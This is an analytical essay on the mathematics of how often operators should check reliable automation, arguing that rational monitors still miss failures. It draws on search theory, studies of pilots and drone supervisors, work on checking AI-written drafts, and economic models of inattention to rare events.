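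The same curve is standard in search theory, where it relates the effort put into a search to the chance of finding the target. The military developed this branch of mathematics for problems such as finding ships at sea. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought the curve fairly realistic for many military searches but a poor fit for others, and it may likewise fit some operators poorly.

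### The best rate

Checking costs cs per minute. Missed failures cost λM e^(−sw) per minute, because λ failures begin each minute, the operator misses a fraction e^(−sw) of them, and each miss costs M. The total cost per minute is

C(s) = cs + λM e^(−sw).

As the operator checks more often, the first term rises steadily, while the second falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Somewhere the total is at its lowest. To find that point, take the derivative of the cost with respect to s:

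dC/ds = c − λMw e^(−sw).

This expression compares the cost of one more check, c, with what that check saves. The check can catch only failures that are still visible, meaning those that began within the last w minutes, and on average there are λw of these. The operator's other checks would catch most of them and miss only a fraction e^(−sw), so the extra check saves λMw e^(−sw) on average. Checking more often is worthwhile as long as this saving exceeds c.

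At the best rate the two amounts are equal, which happens when e^(−sw) = c/(λMw). (The second derivative, λMw² e^(−sw), is positive, so this is a minimum.) The result is easier to read with a name for the same fraction turned upside down. The *stake ratio* is

r = λMw/c,

the expected loss from failures arising in one detection window, divided by the cost of one check. When r is greater than 1, the best checking rate and the chance of a miss at that rate are

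s* = (1/w) ln r and chance of a miss = 1/r,

where ln is the natural logarithm. In words, an operator who checks at the best possible rate makes ln r checks per detection window and misses one failure in every r. Because of the logarithm, the rate responds only weakly to the stakes. Multiplying r by ten adds just 2.3 checks per window.

When r is 1 or less, the operator should never check, so a eutactic operator misses every failure. Even the first check would save at most λMw on average, which is no more than the check costs.

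### A worked example

Suppose a failure is visible for one minute, and missing it is 10,000 times as bad as making one check. If a check takes one second of the operator's time, missing a failure is as bad as losing a little under three hours. That is about right for a spoiled batch in a factory, but far too low for a plane crash.

If the machine fails once an hour, λ is 1/60 per minute and r is 10,000/60, or 167. The natural logarithm of 167 is 5.1, so the operator should check 5.1 times a minute and will miss one failure in 167. The table shows what happens as the machine becomes more reliable.

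| Average time between failures | Stake ratio r | Best checking rate | Share of failures missed | Missed failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 167 | 5.1 checks a minute | 0.6% | 0.006 |
| 10 hours | 16.7 | 2.8 checks a minute | 6% | 0.006 |
| 100 hours | 1.67 | about 1 check every 2 minutes | 60% | 0.006 |
| 200 hours | 0.83 | no checks | 100% | 0.005 |

When the machine fails once in 100 hours, an operator who checks at the best rate still misses 60% of failures. At that rate, the operator spends about 31 an hour on checks and expects to lose 60 an hour to missed failures, a total of 91. Checking once a minute would cut the missed share to 37% but raise the total cost to 97. Never checking would cost 100, so even the best rate saves only 9%.

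Equipment tests scheduled at the best rate can also miss failures. *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter on maintenance, discusses computer faults that come and go. In one example, a fault appears after an average of 24 hours of normal running and lasts an average of 2.4 hours, and one test costs as much as a day's operation. The cheapest schedule is to test about every six hours. By the chapter's formulas, this schedule has only a 36% chance of catching the first fault before it disappears. The testing equipment is perfect, so carelessness cannot explain the misses.

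### A better machine and the same number of misses

In the first three rows of the table, the share of failures missed rises from 0.6% to 60%, but the number missed per hour doesn't change. The operator misses a fraction 1/r of λ failures per minute, so the number of missed failures per minute is

λ/r = c/(Mw).

The failure rate has cancelled out. With the costs in the example, the eutactic operator misses one failure every 10,000 minutes, or about every 167 hours, whether the machine fails every hour or every 100 hours.

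Surprisingly, an operator who checks at the optimal rate misses as many failures per hour, on average, on a machine that fails every 100 hours as on one that fails every hour, if c, M and w are the same for both. The value of one more check depends only on the failures that would otherwise go unseen. The operator therefore adds checks until unseen failures are too rare to justify another, and that threshold is the same for both machines. Reaching it takes about 307 checks an hour for the machine that fails every hour and about 31 for the one that fails every 100 hours. If a machine fails less than once in 167 hours, its failures are too rare to justify any checks, so making it more reliable does reduce the number of missed failures, as the last row of the table shows.

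Up to that threshold, then, the operator's whole benefit from better automation is time freed from checking. An operator who kept checking the improved machine 307 times an hour would miss only one failure in about 16,700 hours. But the total cost would be about 308 an hour instead of 91, and in Moray's terms that operator would be sceptical.

People may find it hard to check as rarely as they should. In an experiment described in *Supervisory sampling and control*, people predicted a fluctuating signal and chose when to sample it, and were penalized for each sample and for their errors. They tended not to choose long prediction intervals, even when those were optimal. This suggests that they sampled too often, although they were tracking a signal that varied continuously, not watching for a machine to fail.

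The exact cancellation depends on there being a detection window, after which the operator gains nothing by finding the failure. *Inspection Policies* also covers equipment such as a standby generator, which stays broken until someone tests it. Every failure is then found eventually, and the loss grows with the time the generator spends broken. The best interval between tests is approximately √(2c₁/(λc₂)), where λ is the failure rate, c₁ is the cost of a test and c₂ is the loss per unit of time while a failure goes undetected. If the generator fails a hundredth as often, the best interval is ten times as long. Each failure goes undetected for ten times as long on average, but the total time spent broken falls to a tenth. As with a detection window, better equipment makes the handling of each failure look worse, but here it also reduces the total harm.

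### The same arithmetic for checking written work

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) derives an equivalent result for a person who checks drafts written by AI. Each draft may contain an error, and the chance of finding it grows with checking time along the same exponential curve. Lijo credits the mathematics to search theory, particularly a 1957 paper by Bernard Koopman. If a draft in the main example contains an error, the checker needs five minutes on average to find it and ten minutes to fix it. An error that nobody finds adds 600 minutes of work later.

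With these costs, the best policy lets an error through in 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI makes errors in 10% of its drafts or in 2%. The better AI cuts checking time from twelve minutes per draft to about four, but it does not improve the finished work. The checker misses 8.5% of the worse AI's errors and 42% of the better AI's, which could easily look like growing carelessness. Once the AI makes errors in fewer than 0.85% of drafts, checking is no longer worthwhile, and further improvement in the AI also improves the finished work.

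The number of missed errors is exactly constant only under particular assumptions. Lijo calculates that if the checker stops at the first error instead of always reading for a planned time, errors get through in 0.84% of drafts when the AI errs in 2% of them, and in 0.60% when it errs in 30%. The rate of missed errors still varies far less than the AI's error rate, but it is slightly higher for the better AI.

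Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked drafts containing nine financial figures. The prompt stated the cost of looking up a figure, the cost of letting an error through and the true error rate. At those costs, checking every figure was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the drafts contained an error. The reviewer nearly always looked up either none of the figures or all nine, and it switched from none to all as the error rate rose from 2% to 5%. This fits the idea that checking is worthwhile only above a threshold error rate. The experiment couldn't test whether the number of missed errors stays constant above that threshold, because looking up all nine figures caught every error Lijo had planted, whereas the exponential curve assumes that no amount of checking makes detection certain.

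Both Lijo's main result and the model of the operator assume that the person checking knows the true failure rate, which is hard to learn when failures are rare. In the worked example, checking stops being worthwhile when the machine fails less than once in 167 hours. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is that low, an operator would need to watch the machine closely for about 500 hours without seeing a failure. Lijo applies the same statistical rule to drafts and finds that someone should check 352 drafts without finding an error before deciding to stop. An operator who stops watching the machine before about 500 hours may be right about it but is partly guessing. After stopping, the operator learns little more about the failure rate, except from accidents.

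### What investigators see

Over 100,000 hours of operation, the machine in the worked example that fails every hour fails about 100,000 times, and eutactic operators miss about 600 of those failures. The machine that fails every 100 hours fails about 1,000 times, and they again miss about 600. Operators of the second machine therefore miss a hundred times the share of failures, although both groups miss about the same number per hour. The share missed determines how likely an operator is to catch a failure once it has happened, while the number missed per hour determines how often people will suffer from a missed one.

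Accident investigators start with a failure that somebody missed, then ask what the operator was doing beforehand. If a machine fails every hour, the operator's last check came on average about 12 seconds before the failure began. If it fails every 100 hours, the last check came about two minutes before. The second operator looks careless by comparison, and an operator who had rightly stopped checking altogether would look even worse.

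The case for the second operator rests on the uneventful hours that accident reports omit. During those hours, the operator made 276 fewer checks per hour than the first machine would have required and used the time for more useful work.

According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), the NTSB's first investigation of a pedestrian's death involving a self-driving vehicle named automation complacency as a major factor, and the NTSB recommended that manufacturers monitor drivers' attentiveness. An investigation of a single collision can establish how closely that driver was watching the road, but not whether drivers in such vehicles miss more failures per mile than they used to. That would require counts of the miles they drove and the failures they caught.

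Laboratory researchers know how many failures their participants caught, but they also usually report this as a share of all failures. According to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), researchers use the term "complacency" to explain why people miss a larger share of automation failures when the automation becomes more reliable. In the worked example, that share rises a hundredfold even though the operators are never complacent.

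People do not necessarily adjust their checking as the model prescribes. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people whose automation had constant reliability caught similar shares of its failures whether it missed two or seven faults per block. If they had followed the model, with r above 1 in both conditions, they would have missed the same number of faults in each, and so a share 3.5 times as large with the more reliable software. Instead, people with the less reliable software missed more faults. This isn't necessarily irrational, since participants had to learn the failure rate during the task. The best checking rate also need not depend on reliability in every task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the same optimum for a flight simulation however reliable the automation was.

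## How the result depends on costs and on how regularly the operator looks

In the worked example, an operator who checks at the best rate still misses 60% of failures when the machine fails once in 100 hours. That figure assumes that a missed failure costs 10,000 times as much as a check, that the operator looks at irregular moments, that every failure stays visible for exactly one minute, and that every look at a failed machine reveals the failure. Changing these assumptions for the same machine shows how much each one matters. As before, a check normally costs 1, the value of one second of the operator's time.

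### How bad a miss is

The cost of a miss, M, has a very large effect.

| Cost of a miss, M | Equivalent in operator's time | Best checking rate | Share of failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.4 hours | no checks | 100% |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | about 1 check every 2 minutes | 60% |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 2.8 checks a minute | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 278 hours | 5.1 checks a minute | 0.6% |

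An operator who checks about once every two minutes is eutactic if a miss costs 10,000, complacent if it costs 100,000, and sceptical if it costs 5,000. Two investigators could therefore watch the same recording of the operator's eyes and reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about how bad a miss would have been.

The accidents that people most want to explain are usually very costly. Suppose M is a billion, or about 32 years of the operator's time, which is closer to the scale of a fatal crash. The best rate is then 12 checks a minute, and the operator misses only one failure in 167,000. Rational checking is a poor excuse for missing such a failure on a machine that fails every 100 hours. It becomes a good excuse again only if such failures are extremely rare. At one failure in ten million hours, the stake ratio returns to 1.67 and the eutactic operator again misses 60% of failures.

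Nobody knows the exact cost of a miss, M, and guessing too low is worse than guessing too high. If a miss costs 100,000 and the operator checks as if it cost 10,000, the total cost is 631 an hour instead of the best possible 229. If a miss costs 10,000 and the operator checks as if it cost 100,000, the total is 175 an hour instead of 91. An operator who thinks the two values equally likely should use their average, 55,000, and check 2.2 times a minute, which is much closer to the best rate for the higher value than for the lower one.

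### What a check takes away

The cost of a check, c, is mostly the value of the other work the operator gives up, so it rises and falls with the workload.

Suppose a miss costs 100,000. When c is 1, the best rate is 2.8 checks a minute. If an engine problem makes each second of the operator's other work ten times as valuable, the best rate falls to about one check every two minutes, and the share of failures missed rises from 6% to 60%. In a quiet hour when c is 0.1, the best rate is 5.1 checks a minute and the operator misses 0.6%. An operator who moves between these rates as the workload changes is eutactic throughout, though a recording of the busy period alone might look like neglect.

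One event can make the operator busier and the machine less reliable. If a storm makes other work ten times as urgent and failures ten times as likely, the two effects cancel and the best checking rate stays the same. An operator who checks less because of the extra work is then complacent, even if they are working hard.

In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants caught nearly all the failures when they had no other tasks. This fits the account, but almost any theory of attention would predict it, so it is weak evidence that participants were weighing costs.

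There is better evidence that people respond to the price of looking. In a pointing task described in *Costly information sampling* (2019), participants gave up money to gather information that could help them win a reward. They adjusted correctly when the costs changed, but almost all gathered more information than was optimal. Participants in *Supervisory sampling and control* also seemed to sample too often. In Moray's terms, both groups were sceptical. However, the experimenters put an explicit price on each sample, whereas an operator has to guess how much a glance at the automation will set back other work.

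### Checking by the clock

Now suppose the operator checks at exact intervals of T minutes, and every failure is visible for w minutes. If T is longer than w, the operator catches a fraction w/T of failures and misses the rest. The total cost per minute is

c/T + λM(1 − w/T) = λM − (λMw − c)/T.

Suppose the operator checks at perfectly regular intervals. When the stake ratio r is greater than 1, λMw is greater than c, and shortening the interval T keeps lowering the cost until T equals w. One check then falls in every window, so the operator misses no failures. When r is less than 1, the cost is lowest if the operator never checks.

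With M at 10,000, checking exactly once a minute costs 60 an hour, compared with 91 for the best irregular checking. The advantage grows with the stakes. If M is a million, regular checking still costs 60 an hour and misses nothing, while irregular checking costs 367.

An optimal monitor of reliable automation therefore does not always miss failures. If all failures last equally long and r is above 1, an optimal monitor misses some only if they cannot keep to a schedule or have good reason not to.

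Senders doubted that anyone could look at exact intervals. Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020), in *On Senders's Models of Visual Sampling Behavior*, quote him calling the periodic sampler "unrealistic". Unless the intervals happened to fit together, someone watching several instruments would sometimes be due to look at two at once and would have to delay one look.

Senders also proposed a model in which the observer picks the next dial at random, with fixed odds. In an example from Eisma and colleagues, each look lasts 0.3 seconds and one dial receives 13.3% of the looks, so the observer returns to it every 2.25 seconds on average. If a failure on that dial were visible for 2.25 seconds, the observer would miss it about 34% of the time. The exponential curve gives 37%, so it is a reasonable approximation for this kind of observer.

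Looks can be irregular without being random, because an observer can return sooner to a pointer that was near its limit at the last look. But if a machine fails without warning, the operator has no such cue for when to look next.

The timing also doesn't have to be perfect. An operator who aims to check every 50 seconds and is never more than 10 seconds late will still catch every failure that lasts a minute. This schedule costs 72 an hour, compared with 91 for irregular checking. A simple timer might be enough to keep the operator on it.

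A stronger reason for irregular checks is that an operator who waits for a pause in other work can lose less by looking than one who stops in the middle of a calculation because a timer has gone off. Maintenance engineers face the same choice. *Optimal periodic and random inspections with first, last and overtime policies* (Zhao and Nakagawa, 2015) considers equipment whose work cannot conveniently stop for an inspection at a fixed time, and calculates how much cheaper inspections at random times must be to be worth adopting. For replacing parts, *Comparisons of Replacement Policies with Constant and Random Times* (Nakagawa and Zhao, 2013) found that fixed times are better when the costs are equal.

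When M is 10,000 and a scheduled check costs 1, irregular checks made at convenient moments do better than a perfect schedule if each costs less than about 0.42. At 0.42, the two policies have the same total cost, but irregular checking misses a quarter of failures and the perfect schedule misses none. If irregular checks cost slightly less than that, the best policy is to check irregularly and miss almost a quarter of failures, even for an operator who could keep perfect time. When M is 100,000, irregular checks would have to cost less than 0.18 to do better.

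### Failures that do not last equally long

A perfectly regular schedule catches every failure only if each one lasts at least as long as the interval between checks. In practice, how long a failure can be detected depends on the fault and on who is looking. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* gives the example of a car exhaust that is about to fall off. If its bolts are working loose, vibration and noise may warn the driver for days or weeks. If a support bracket has corroded through, the driver gets almost no warning, although a mechanic looking underneath could have seen the damage weeks or months earlier.

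Suppose the time a failure stays visible follows an exponential distribution with an average of one minute. About 15% of failures are then visible for less than ten seconds, and about 5% for more than three minutes.

For an operator who checks every T minutes, the time from the start of a failure to the next check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. The chance that a window lasts longer than u minutes is e^(−u). Averaging this over all values of u from 0 to T gives the share of failures that the operator catches:

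share caught = (1 − e^(−T))/T.

Wang's general formula for industrial inspections gives the same result. Adding the cost of the checks and minimising the total gives a condition for the best interval,

1 − (1 + T)e^(−T) = 1/r.

With M at 10,000, r is 1.67 and the best interval between checks is about 2.0 minutes. An operator who checks at exactly this interval misses about 57% of failures. Checking more often would catch more of them, but some failures are shorter than any worthwhile interval.

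If the operator checks irregularly as well, a failure goes unnoticed when its window closes before the next check. The chance of this is 1/(1 + sw), where s is the checking rate and w is now the average window. At the best rate, the share missed is 1/√r. The table compares the four combinations, each at the best checking rate.

| Cost of a miss, M | Equal windows, regular checks | Equal windows, irregular checks | Varying windows, regular checks | Varying windows, irregular checks |
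|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 60% | 57% | 77% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 6% | 17% | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0.6% | 5% | 8% |

The operator stops missing failures only when the windows are all the same length and the checks are regular. When windows vary, regular checking helps much less, and a eutactic operator misses an appreciable share of failures even at high stakes. This makes Moray and Inagaki's conclusion more robust than the case of perfect timing suggests, since few machines always leave the same amount of time to catch a failure.

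Varying windows also mean that better automation reduces the number of misses instead of leaving it unchanged. The eutactic operator now misses λ/√r failures per minute, which is proportional to the square root of the failure rate. If a machine fails a hundredth as often, the operator misses a share of its failures ten times as large, but only a tenth as many failures in total. The standby generator followed the same square-root pattern.

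### Looks that do not reveal the failure

The analysis so far assumes that every look at a failed machine reveals the failure. Industrial inspectors are less reliable, and Wang reports that none of the case studies using his approach supported the assumption of perfect inspection.

Return to irregular checks and equal windows, and suppose each look reveals a failure with probability p. Out of s looks a minute, only ps are effective on average, so the chance of a miss is e^(−psw). Minimising the total cost as before gives

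best checking rate = ln(pr)/(pw) and share missed = 1/(pr),

as long as pr is greater than 1. If it isn't, the operator should never check.

With M at 100,000, a display that reveals only half of failures at each look raises the share missed from 6% to 12%. The operator should check more often to compensate, 4.2 times a minute instead of 2.8. With M at 10,000, the same display lowers pr to 0.83, and the operator should stop checking. A poor display can therefore justify either more checking or none, depending on the stakes.

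The formula assumes that each look gives the operator an independent chance of noticing a failure. This assumption poorly fits the officers of the Royal Majesty, who read their GPS receiver about thirty times without noticing the letters SOL and DR. If each reading had given them even an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing, they would have had only a 4% chance of missing the letters all thirty times. Whatever kept them from seeing the letters at one reading probably also kept them from seeing the letters at the next.

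If the operator instead always recognises half of all failures and never recognises the other half, the best rate with M at 100,000 falls to 2.1 checks a minute. The operator then misses 56% of failures, the 50% they can never recognise and another 6% that fall between checks. When each look had an independent 50% chance of revealing a failure, the operator missed 12%. To judge an operator's misses, an investigator therefore has to know whether another look would have helped.

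### Whose costs count

Different people bear the losses from a missed failure. The operator may lose a job, the employer may lose a batch of chemicals, and people living nearby may breathe the fumes. Using Moray's categories requires a value for M, but they do not specify whose losses to include.

If a miss costs the factory 10,000 and its neighbours another 90,000, the factory's best policy is 0.5 checks a minute, which misses 60% of failures. When the neighbours' losses are included, the best policy is 2.8 checks a minute, which misses 6%. An operator who follows the factory's policy exactly is therefore eutactic if only the factory's losses count, but complacent if everyone's do. The operator's own incentives may differ from both. For example, an operator who would be dismissed for an accident but never criticised for slow work has a reason to check more often than the employer would like.

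Economists have studied a similar conflict between private and public interests. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2012), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, asked why people were so unprepared for the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 and the nuclear accident at Fukushima in 2011. In their model, people decide in advance how to act in normal times and in a rare event, but they can do only a limited amount of thinking. They divide it so that

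The probability of the rare event multiplied by the expected loss from acting badly in it equals the probability of normal times multiplied by the expected loss from acting badly in them.

In the economists' model, if the rare event is a thousandth as likely as normal times, people accept an expected loss in that event a thousand times as large as in normal times. Similarly, in the checking model with equal windows and irregular checks, an operator whose machine fails a hundredth as often misses a share of failures a hundred times as large. People in the economists' model give no thought to an event that is rare enough, just as the operator stops checking when r falls to 1.

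Maćkowiak and Wiederholt identify three conditions that leave people unprepared for an event: it is improbable, planning for normal times teaches little about what to do in it, and people benefit from acting as others do. Under the third condition, each person has less reason to think about the event if others are not thinking about it. A modest overlap between normal and unusual times helps little. If the best actions in normal times and in the rare event have a correlation of 0.5, thinking about normal times alone removes at most a quarter of the uncertainty about the rare event.

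At Fukushima, an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the cooling system. Workers opened the emergency manual and found no instructions for venting a reactor without electricity. The event was improbable but conceivable. Someone at a June 2009 meeting attended by officials of the company that ran the plant had brought up an earthquake in the year 869 that sent a tsunami more than two miles inland in the same region.

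A long quiet period can reduce preparation further, even among people who learn rationally from experience. In one of the economists' examples, the event has a 1% chance of happening in each period, and people start with the correct estimate. After 100 periods without the event, their estimate has fallen to 0.5%. When it happens, the estimate jumps back to about 1%, so their attention is lowest just before the event. In the worked example with M at 10,000, halving the estimated failure rate would have a larger effect, because r would fall to 0.83 and the operator would stop checking.

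People who are unprepared for a rare event may still have chosen well from society's point of view. In a 2014 revision, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt show that the best division of attention for each person is also the best for society if everyone bears the full consequences of their own mistakes and nobody's results depend on what others do. Under those conditions, forcing people to prepare more for the rare event would do more harm than good, because they would handle normal times less well.

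This changes when people have limited liability, meaning their own losses stop at a maximum while society bears the rest. They are already worse prepared for rare events, so their mistakes during these events are more likely to push their losses to the maximum. Beyond it, they gain nothing by making the outcome less bad. Under fairly broad conditions, they therefore prepare less than society would want. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2018), who published the model as *Lack of preparation for rare events*, described such people as "consciously unprepared". A company that can lose at most its own value is in this position, and so is the factory that doesn't pay for its neighbours' losses.

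The effect of the pressure to act like others is harder to judge. Someone who thinks carefully about a rare event is more likely to respond well to it, which can benefit everyone. But careful thought also makes the average response harder for others to predict. People may give the rare event too little or too much attention, depending on which effect is larger.

The Fukushima accident is only weak evidence for any of this. In the 2012 version of the paper, the economists explained the company's lack of preparation partly by the tendency to punish companies less when others are failing too. In the 2014 version, they explained it partly by limited liability instead, and treated the pressure to act like others as only a possibility. An empty page in a manual is consistent with both explanations and with simple neglect.

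## What a missed failure shows about the operator

Moray and Inagaki concluded that a missed failure does not distinguish a rational operator from a negligent one, because both miss some failures. This can mean that a miss does not prove complacency or, more strongly, that it is no evidence of complacency at all, so an investigator who learns of a miss should think no worse of the operator than before.

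If an operator who checks at the best rate still misses some failures, a miss does not prove complacency. It is generally still some evidence of complacency, because an operator who checks too seldom misses more. Similarly, a cough does not prove pneumonia, since healthy people cough too, but it should make a doctor a little more suspicious because people with pneumonia cough more. The useful question is how strong the evidence from a miss is.

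### How far one miss should change an investigator's mind

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another. If 80% of people with pneumonia cough and 10% of people without it do, a cough has a likelihood ratio of 8 to 1 in favour of pneumonia. A doctor who learns that a patient has a cough updates the odds of pneumonia by multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio.

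Take two operators of the same machine, one eutactic and one who checks half as often. In the checking model with irregular checks and equal detection windows, the eutactic operator misses a share 1/r of failures, where r is the stake ratio. The other operator makes half as many checks per window and misses e^(−s*w/2), which is 1/√r. Dividing the second share by the first gives

likelihood ratio of one miss = √r.

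The table applies this to the machines in the worked example, where a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a check.

| Average time between failures | Missed at the best rate | Missed at half that rate | Likelihood ratio of one miss | Misses in a row needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.6% | 7.7% | 13 to 1 | 2 |
| 10 hours | 6% | 24% | 4.1 to 1 | 3 |
| 100 hours | 60% | 77% | 1.3 to 1 | 12 |

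Suppose an investigator initially thinks the two kinds of operator are equally likely. The investigator should be 93% confident that the operator checks at half the best rate after one miss on the machine that fails every hour, but only 56% confident after one miss on the machine that fails every 100 hours.

Further misses strengthen the evidence that an operator checks too rarely, but they accumulate slowly. The more reliable machine takes about 1,200 hours to fail 12 times, and even the half-rate operator has only a 5% chance of missing all 12. Most records will include some catches, and each catch favours eutactic checking over half-rate checking by 1.8 to 1. With a half-rate operator's typical mix of misses and catches, it takes about 44 failures for the evidence to favour half-rate checking by 20 to 1. That many failures take 4,400 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

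One missed failure is also weak evidence of complete neglect. An operator who never checks the more reliable machine misses every failure, but a eutactic operator misses 60% of them, so the likelihood ratio of one miss is only 1.67 to 1. When r is 1 or below, the eutactic operator never checks either, and the stronger claim is true because nobody can check less often than that.

For given stakes, a missed failure is the weakest evidence against the operator when the automation is most reliable. Higher stakes make the evidence stronger. If the loss from a miss on the machine that fails every 100 hours is a billion instead of 10,000, the ratio rises to about 400 to 1. If the model's other assumptions held, an investigator of a fatal crash could reasonably treat one miss as strong evidence against the operator.

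A single missed failure is often weak evidence that an operator checks too rarely. If detection windows vary in the way described earlier, with many short ones and a few long ones, the eutactic operator misses 1/√r of failures and the half-rate operator misses 2/(1 + √r). The second share is always less than twice the first, so the likelihood ratio from one miss stays below 2 to 1, however high the stakes. Many of the missed failures are so brief that either operator would probably have missed them.

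A miss is also weaker evidence when the operator can't recognise some failures. On the machine that fails every 100 hours, where a miss costs 100,000, one miss normally has a ratio of 4.1 to 1. If half of all failures look normal to the operator however often they check, the ratio drops to 1.2 to 1. The miss may then be due to a bad display, and is very weak evidence of how often the operator looked at it.

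### An hour of looking

An investigator who can record the operator's checks can estimate the checking rate without waiting for failures. On the machine that fails every 100 hours, with a miss costing 10,000, the eutactic operator makes about 31 checks an hour and the half-rate operator about 15. A one-hour recording with 15 checks favours the half-rate operator by a likelihood ratio of about 140 to 1.

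The comparison still depends on knowing the best rate and on the hour being typical. It also counts every look as a check, even if the operator took nothing in. Even with these faults, an hour of recording is better evidence than a year of outcomes.

### The gap between 33% and 82%

Laboratory experiments also get around the shortage of failures, by pooling results from many people. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people whose automation had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, and people whose automation varied in reliability caught 82%. Each group of twelve faced about 540 failures before the final breakdown. The groups behaved differently, but that doesn't show that either was below the optimum.

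If participants checked at irregular times and recognised every fault they looked at, the two scores correspond to about 2.4 and 10.3 checks a minute. If the same tasks and instructions gave both groups the same optimal rate, at most one group could have been following it, which suggests that the gap reflects a departure from the optimum. Concluding that the constant group was the one that departed also depends on the doubtful finding that the other group's extra checks did not hurt its performance elsewhere.

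The counterargument is that the groups may have had different optimal checking rates. Their situations were the same in the first ten minutes, when half of each group had the more reliable software and half the less reliable. Parasuraman and colleagues reported a gap that grew over the later blocks. From the second block on, people in the variable group had reason to doubt that the next ten minutes would resemble the last.

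Under the checking model, a person who can't tell whether the software is currently missing two faults per block or seven should check as if it missed the average, 4.5. This rate is higher than the average of the two rates they would use if they knew, but by at most 1.1 looks a minute. The gap between the groups was about eight looks a minute. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* doesn't justify even this small increase, because its best rate is the same at every level of reliability.

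However, neither calculation includes the value of what a person learns by looking. When reliability keeps changing, a person who looks at the gauges also learns how much to look in the next few minutes. That information is less useful to someone whose software has behaved the same way for an hour, so the variable group's best rate could have been more than 1.1 looks a minute above the constant group's.

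The participants also had to learn the failure rate from the failures they noticed. When someone pressed the right key, the pointer jumped back to the centre and stayed still for a second and a half. The researchers describe no signal for a failure that nobody caught. Someone whose software missed seven faults per block, and who caught a third of them, would have seen about two, the same number a perfectly attentive person would have seen with the better software. Checking rarely can therefore make automation seem more reliable than it is, which then seems to justify checking rarely. Such a person checks too little for the true failure rate, but may check enough for the rate they have seen, unless they allow for failures that came and went between checks.

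The reaction times give some reason to doubt the looking rates. In this model, a group that looks four times as often should also catch its failures about a second sooner on average, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no effect on reaction time. The experiment may have been too small to detect a one-second difference. Or some people in the constant group may have watched normally while others ignored the gauges, or the same people may have done each at different times. Either pattern would lower the share of failures caught without slowing responses to the rest, and the 33% average might then describe very few people in the group.

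The gap seems too large for uncertainty about the current failure rate to explain much of it, so at least one group was probably some way from its best checking rate. It was more likely the constant group, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm that.

### Sixteen airline pilots

In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were busy with a burned-out landing-gear light and did not notice their aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by making one of the two pilots the "pilot monitoring", whose duties include announcing when the aircraft is nearing or leaving an assigned altitude. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) studied how well experienced pilots do this job.

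Researchers put sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours each, in a full-motion simulator. Another airline pilot, working with the researchers, sat in the other seat. Each participant had nine altitudes to announce during descents of about 15 minutes. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the participant was thinking about the flight or something else.

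The pilots missed 35 of the 142 announcements that the researchers recorded, or 25%. Only one pilot made all nine announcements. Performance did not decline significantly during a descent, so fading attention does not explain the misses, though a quarter of an hour is a short time to keep watch.

Other tasks explain more of the missed announcements. Pilots made 42% of announcements (11 of 26) when they were talking to air traffic control or the other pilot, or operating the aircraft's systems, as the announcement fell due. They made 82% (93 of 113) when they were only monitoring. Moray and Inagaki's argument predicts this kind of miss, because the pilot's attention was on another part of the job.

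Casner and Schooler's results do not show that the pilots divided their attention well. A pilot knows the next assigned altitude in advance and can see it approaching, so a rational pilot could often postpone other work for a few seconds. The pilots apparently didn't, since they were busy almost as often when an announcement was due (19% of those moments) as when the experimenter asked about their thoughts (22%). Casner and Schooler suggest that the pilots may not have been free to put off requests from others, or may have overestimated their ability to do two things at once.

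Twenty of the 35 misses happened when the pilot had no other visible task. A eutactic operator would use that time to check the automation more often. These pilots were thinking about something else 43% of the time when they were not busy, compared with 10% when they were busy.

Mind wandering could still be a sensible use of attention. Casner and Schooler discuss Kurzban and colleagues' theory that people let their minds wander when they judge that their attention would be more useful elsewhere. Two of Casner and Schooler's results fit this theory. The pilots' minds wandered from the start of each descent, as one would expect of people who already knew they were seldom needed. Their minds also wandered more when no announcement was pending (43% of the time, compared with 31%).

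Pilots had fairly weak control over when their thoughts drifted. During the final approach, 84% of off-task thoughts fell in the breaks between announcements, but so did 81 of the 110 questions about what pilots were thinking (74%), so thoughts that drifted at random would have looked much the same. Earlier in the descent, when there were few breaks, most off-task thoughts came while an announcement was pending. Pilots who reported an off-task thought had made only 68% of the announcements due just before the question, compared with 91% for those who reported thinking about the flight.

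The monitoring pilots' minds also wandered about equally often whether the other pilot was using the most advanced automation or flying by hand, even though flying by hand leaves more room for error. When the automation was flying, the pilot in charge of the controls reported off-task thoughts 21% of the time and the monitoring pilot 41%, although both were mainly watching the automation.

Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested directly whether mind wandering depends on how reliable the automation is. Sixteen people each supervised a simulated drone's autopilot in two sessions of about 50 minutes. The autopilot chose the wrong way around obstacles 40% of the time in one session and 7% in the other. People trusted the worse autopilot less and found it more demanding to supervise, but their minds wandered about as often with either one. Unrelated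 thoughts increased with time, from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. If people allocated attention according to how often the autopilot needed correction, their minds should have wandered less with the worse one. But even the better autopilot made five mistakes in a session, and participants had to acknowledge its manoeuvres with a click, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a supervisor almost never has to act.

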